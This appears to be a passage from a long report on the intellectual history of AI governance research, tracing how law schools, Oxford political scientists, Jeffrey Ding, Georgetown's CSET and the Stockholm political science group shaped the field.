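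Sceptics answer that if very powerful AI arrives soon, the decisions of a few developers will matter far more than those of compliance departments in banks and hospitals. That is probably true for rules on frontier models, which apply to only a handful of companies, but rules on hiring software or medical systems apply to thousands. The European example also suggests that training in AI safety is not enough, because the officers lacked money and authority as well as knowledge.

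The two sides also disagree about lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Those who want the safety community to help such families say that a suit may be their only way to get redress, that it can uncover internal documents, and that legislators listen to real cases. Opponents expect rich companies to absorb the cost and concentrate on protecting themselves in court. They also fear losing the goodwill of safety researchers inside the companies. The threat of a suit can make a company cautious about what it writes down, but a suit can also produce the records an outside investigator needs, which a friendly relationship with the company's staff rarely does.

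Law schools have been building their own programmes. Harvard started an initiative on AI and the law in 2023, the University of Texas has a programme on AI innovation and law, and in 2025 Berkeley began offering a master's degree in law with a specialisation in AI. At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Noam Kolt runs a laboratory on governing AI. Arbel and Peter Salib of the University of Houston are among the professors behind the Center for Law & AI Risk, which encourages legal research on catastrophic harm. Most of these programmes also cover many subjects other than extreme risks, such as copyright, privacy and lawyers' use of AI.

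The founders of the Legal Priorities Project considered opening a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years of the project's launch. Their institute remains an independent nonprofit, which lets it choose its subjects and publish quickly. But it can't award degrees or give its researchers tenure, and it relies on donors who mostly share its view of what matters.

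## How political scientists and area specialists entered the field

Like the lawyers, some political scientists joined the founders' institutes, while others entered the field from universities with no links to effective altruism. Policy centres in Washington also brought people into the field by hiring them for their knowledge of security or China. Many area specialists, scholars who study a particular country or region through its language, sources and institutions, entered through those centres.

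### Political scientists at Oxford

Dafoe, a political scientist, recruited from his own discipline early. In June 2018 he and Baobao Zhang, who had trained in political science at Yale, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Zhang later co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* with Bullock, Chen and four others. Dafoe wrote its first chapter and Ben Garfinkel wrote another. Robert Trager, an international relations scholar from the University of California, Los Angeles, helped with Dafoe's programme and later became co-director of an AI governance initiative at Oxford.

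These scholars mostly built better models to answer questions the founders had already asked. In 2022 Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built a new model of the AI race. By Hatz's account, it combined an arms race, in which each side weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, with a patent race, in which nobody knows who will finish first and the winner gains most. They found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, which agrees with the 2013 model. They also found that investment in safety can make a disaster more likely.

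Suppose an early version of a system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a mature version has a 10% chance, and a government will release anything with a risk of up to 20%. The government waits for the mature version. Now suppose safety research cuts both risks by two-fifths. The early version's risk falls to 18%, so the government releases it at once, and the risk it runs rises from 10% to 18%. If it had waited, its risk would have fallen to 6%. Armstrong and colleagues had treated precautions only as something that slows a team down, so their model could not produce this result.

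Trager also worked with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Richard Jordan on a 2024 paper that revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of putting a dangerous technology under international control. They acknowledged that this would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

Dafoe's 2018 research programme covered both AI races and international control of AI. The Oxford group did much less work on legislatures and agencies, probably because most of its political scientists came from international relations, which studies how states deal with each other. A specialist in deterrence may know little about how a Senate committee works.

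### Jeffrey Ding's career

Jeffrey Ding was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa City, where his parents sent him to three hours of Chinese classes every weekend. He majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship to study international relations. He recalls in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that Oxford's new governance centre was looking for interns and had listed "Chinese language expertise preferred".

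While working on his first report, Ding read the 500-page book on AI by Tencent and a government think tank, which few Western analysts had studied. He translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues. The emails grew into *ChinAI*, a weekly newsletter that usually includes a full translation of a Chinese article or policy paper. He stayed at Oxford for a doctorate and held a fellowship at Stanford. By June 2023 he was an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

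The founders knew early on that they needed someone who could read Chinese, though they listed it only as a preference for an internship. They were lucky to get Ding. Besides supplying facts about China for the existing race model, he asked people who used the word "race" what the countries were racing for. He told McKinsey Global Institute that these people often couldn't answer.

He was also interested in what he called "unsexy AI". For example, he translated an article about using cameras and software to find defects in knives on a production line. He said leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1%, while those in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland could get as low as 0.2% or 0.3%. A government that wants AI to reduce manufacturing defects has little reason to care who builds a superintelligence first.

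Ding developed that interest into a theory in his academic work. He distinguishes a country's ability to make new discoveries from its ability to spread them through its economy, which he calls diffusion capacity. In the late nineteenth century, the United States produced few major innovations but was very good at applying European ones, such as advances in chemical engineering. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union had many excellent scientists but struggled to use their discoveries across the economy. Ding thinks analysts focus too much on discoveries and too little on diffusion.

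To compare the United States with China, he counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. About 400 American universities and 100 Chinese ones met this low threshold, which was meant to show where ordinary AI engineers could train. The count is weak evidence of how many businesses use AI, and China has since spread the technology faster than he expected. The theory can still be a better guide to national power than a model in which the first team to finish wins everything, even if it is wrong about China in 2026.

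### A centre for Washington

Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. He said in Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply.

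CSET's founders had the government experience that the Oxford group lacked. Open Philanthropy, which funded the center, profiled eight of them in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and five had held federal posts. They included a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. William Hannas had taught Chinese at Georgetown and followed Chinese science for the CIA.

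Helen Toner linked CSET to the founders' circle. She had advised Open Philanthropy's grantmakers on AI policy, then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's governance centre. She has degrees in chemical engineering and security studies and a diploma in languages, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. She became interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

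Open Philanthropy hoped to change how officials thought. Like Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary who had helped with Dafoe's programme, it thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. A lead over a rival does not prevent accidents, and pursuing one can cause them. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that useful advice might be impossible so early, that the centre might prompt premature regulation, and that the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny.

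Matheny had left by August 2021, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET that month, bringing its three grants to about $102 million. By then the centre had more than fifty full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The centre had got around one of the problems Green-Lowe later complained of, because its researchers wrote for officials and some later worked in government themselves.

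It is less clear that this changed officials' aims. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. Open Philanthropy had thought that officials overvalued keeping a lead. But CSET was only one of many influences on officials, who might have cared even less about accidents without it.

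CSET has probably done most to close the disciplinary gap through translation. Ben Murphy, who runs this work, spent fourteen years at the CIA and has a master's degree in East Asian studies, according to CSET's *Data Science*. His glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms has been public since December 2024. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the centre warns that Murphy is the glossary's sole author, that he is not an expert in most of the technical fields it covers, and that party slogans are hard even for experts to translate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, started a broader translation project in February 2022, according to CSIS's *Interpret*. A researcher who reads no Chinese can now compare translations of a disputed passage, which was much harder when Dafoe wrote his programme.

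Ding emphasised economic growth in China, while Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang wrote papers for CSET on research that might lead to general AI. Their employers may partly explain the difference. CSET writes for security officials, so it has more reason to study what a rival might build than what a provincial governor wants.

CSET's staff list also gives a rough idea of the skills such a centre needs. In July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people, seven of them non-resident fellows or outside affiliates. Of the other 49, twelve worked mainly with data, software or surveys, and three worked mainly on China or translation. Several others write about China under general titles such as research analyst. The list gives job titles, not degrees, so it can't show how many staff are political scientists.

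### AI reaches the political science journals

University departments took up AI governance more slowly. In November 2022 the *Journal of European Public Policy* published a special issue on the subject, introduced by *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022). The five editors, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, worked in politics, science and technology studies, ethics and other social sciences.

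Sönke Ehret's article in the issue shows what the discipline's methods could add. To find out which features of an algorithm make people want to ban it, he ran the same experiment in Chile, China, Germany, India and Britain. In each round, people compared two imaginary algorithms that differed in features such as whether they shared data without consent, whether anyone could explain their decisions, and how they would affect jobs. They chose which of the two to prohibit and rated both on a seven-point scale. Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by making people choose between whole packages of features, which is hard to do by asking about privacy or jobs separately.

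Dafoe asked in 2018 how public opinion might affect AI regulation, and Ehret's experiment in Germany, Britain, India, China and Chile gives a partial answer. In all five countries, a higher risk of unemployment made people more likely to choose a ban. Breaches of social norms mattered more than economic effects only in Germany and Britain. But people in India and China objected to privacy violations almost as strongly as people in Britain did, which is evidence against the common assumption that Chinese people don't care about privacy. In Chile, such violations appeared to make no difference. Everywhere except Britain, people were about as satisfied when only experts could understand an algorithm as when everyone could.

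The other articles compared governments and companies. Christian Djeffal and two colleagues read national AI strategies and sorted most states into those that rely on companies to regulate themselves and those that take a more active role. Graeme Auld and colleagues found that companies and campaign groups first used private ethical standards to keep governments out, and more recently began to contribute proposals to government rule-making. Seung-Hun Hong and colleagues compared the rules for self-driving vehicles in South Korea and Britain and built an index of how flexible such rules are.

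None of this research dealt with the founders' main worry. By Büthe and colleagues' account, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argued in the opening article that it was premature to worry about governing artificial general intelligence, and that governments should concentrate on the large digital platforms. The editors suggested that governing the uses of AI might work better than governing the technology. The introduction appeared online on November 4, 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT was released. Within about a year, European negotiators had agreed on duties for general-purpose models regardless of how they were used. Political scientists could have helped the founders understand regulation better at the time, but many would have advised against working on the most powerful models at all.

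### The Stockholm agenda

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) set out the fullest plan for political science research on AI governance. They argued that political scientists had paid more attention to applications of AI, such as autonomous weapons, than to the emerging global rules. They found the existing work on those rules mainly descriptive or policy-oriented, and wanted research that tests and develops theories. Five of the six authors were political scientists, four at Stockholm University and one at Gothenburg, and the sixth was a legal scholar at Stockholm.

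Tallberg and colleagues used a Council of Europe inventory to show that there was something to study. Between 2015 and 2021 it recorded 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations, which had overtaken national authorities in 2020. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as an initiative. Tallberg and colleagues also cite an OECD database of more than 700 national AI policy initiatives. If that is the right national total, the international share of initiatives falls from 52% to about 19%. Such a tally also gives a set of voluntary principles the same weight as a binding law. The inventory shows that international organisations had become very active, but not that they had become more important than governments.

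In the empirical half of the agenda, researchers would first describe the rules. A new rule can come from reinterpreting an old one, adding to it, or writing a new framework. For example, an amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic added provisions on automated vehicles. Researchers would then place each arrangement on five scales.

| Scale | One end | Other end | Where AI governance stood |
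|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many uses of AI, as in the EU's AI Act | One use, as in the talks on autonomous weapons | A mixture |
| Centralisation | One leading body, as in world trade | Many overlapping bodies, as in environmental policy | Heavily decentralised |
| Legal force | Binding law | Voluntary principles and standards | Mostly voluntary |
| Rule-maker | Public authorities | Private bodies, such as engineers' associations | Mainly public |
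| Purpose | Military | Civilian | A mixture |

They concluded, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp had in 2020, that AI governance was a regime complex.

The next step is to explain why the rules look like this. Scholars who focus on power would explain the AI Act by the size of the European market, which can turn an EU rule into a world standard, as happened with data protection. Those who focus on interests would point to what member states gain from common rules, and those who focus on ideas would point to the campaigners who made fundamental rights part of the debate. All three explanations fit, but a theory can be easy to apply without explaining much. None of them easily explains why France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules late in the negotiations. To explain that, researchers have to study how companies influence their own governments. In *Theorizing global AI governance*, Tallberg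 (2026) added domestic politics to his list of the most useful explanations, and called for research on whether the rules work, who benefits and whether people accept them.

The agenda also covered what companies and campaign groups want from AI rules, whether international bodies let them in, whether they take part, and whether they change the result. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith answered the first of these questions for Europe in 2024, using responses to public consultations on EU rules for AI. All types of group supported some regulation. Businesses favoured looser rules than the others, and the difference was greater in countries with strong AI industries. Respondents choose to take part, and a company may exaggerate its support for rules, so the responses show public positions better than private ones. An advocate still needs this kind of evidence to predict who will oppose a bill.

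The normative half of the agenda concerns what good AI governance would be. In most earlier work, including Dafoe's programme, researchers identified a danger or benefit and looked for institutions that would reduce the danger or secure the benefit. Tallberg and colleagues wanted researchers to examine how people make the rules as well as what the rules achieve, and to study justice and democracy in both.

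| Ideal | Question about procedure | Question about outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Do AI systems treat similar people alike? | Who gets the gains from AI, and who bears the losses? |
| Democracy | Do the people affected have a say in the rules? | Can they hold the rule-makers to account? |

The political scientists who entered the field thought researchers had neglected who gains and loses from AI, and who has a say in how it is governed. Google and the EU's expert group, for example, had both declared that AI should not reinforce bias, but citizens never gave Google authority to make rules for them. A researcher who looks only at outcomes would miss that difference in authority.

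### New methods and new questions

Furendal and Lundgren, two of the 2023 authors, edited the *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which shows how much the discipline had developed in three years. It has 24 chapters by 37 people, none of whom is among the eleven early figures from Oxford and its circle whose work the first section tabulated. Its subjects include Japan's diplomacy on AI, China's approach to regulation, technical standards, gender and the future of work. In their introduction, Furendal and Lundgren divide the chapters into those that explain the existing arrangements and those that judge them.

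Several chapters address questions that the founders rarely raised. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, ask what anyone may legitimately control and who should have a say in it. Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, treats experts as competing to define AI as an object of global governance, which makes the founders themselves a subject of research. Both chapters take up points that Cremer, Kemp and the STS scholars had made earlier.

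Other chapters apply new methods to older questions. Hatz's review of work on nuclear history and AI is more systematic than anything the founders wrote on the subject, but it depends partly on their research. She names five works that examine the early years of nuclear technology, and people from the founders' circle wrote or co-wrote three of them. Tallberg and colleagues also relied on Ding's Oxford report for China's military ambitions and on Zaidi and Dafoe for the Baruch Plan. University researchers built on some of the earlier amateur work and left the rest alone, rather than replacing it with their own.

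The newcomers' employers seem to have influenced their questions at least as much as their training did. Political scientists at Oxford worked on races and catastrophe, CSET's staff on what a rival state could do, and the Stockholm group on the discipline's theories. Each group also had readers to satisfy. Tallberg and colleagues applied the standards of academic journals when they criticised earlier work as policy-oriented, but a minister with a decision to make soon would probably consider that focus on policy a strength.

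### A late discipline

About five years after Dafoe published his programme, the Stockholm group still described research on global AI governance as in its infancy. So the founders could not have looked up how governments bargain over AI rules when they wrote their first proposals, because political scientists had hardly studied it.

Although the founders can be excused for not knowing things nobody had yet found out, most of the political science missing from their proposals was decades old, including Allison's models of how governments make decisions and China scholars' work on divisions within the Chinese state. Those scholars weren't writing about AI, but a founder who talked to the right colleague could have applied their work to it.

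Political science had its own blind spot about AI. A political scientist who waited for enough data on frontier AI before studying it would have started after governments had begun to regulate it. By 2026 some departments had made AI governance a speciality. Schiff, who wrote *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), teaches political science at Purdue University in Indiana and co-directs a laboratory on governing AI. A student there therefore no longer has to present the subject as a case of something else, as students did in 2018.
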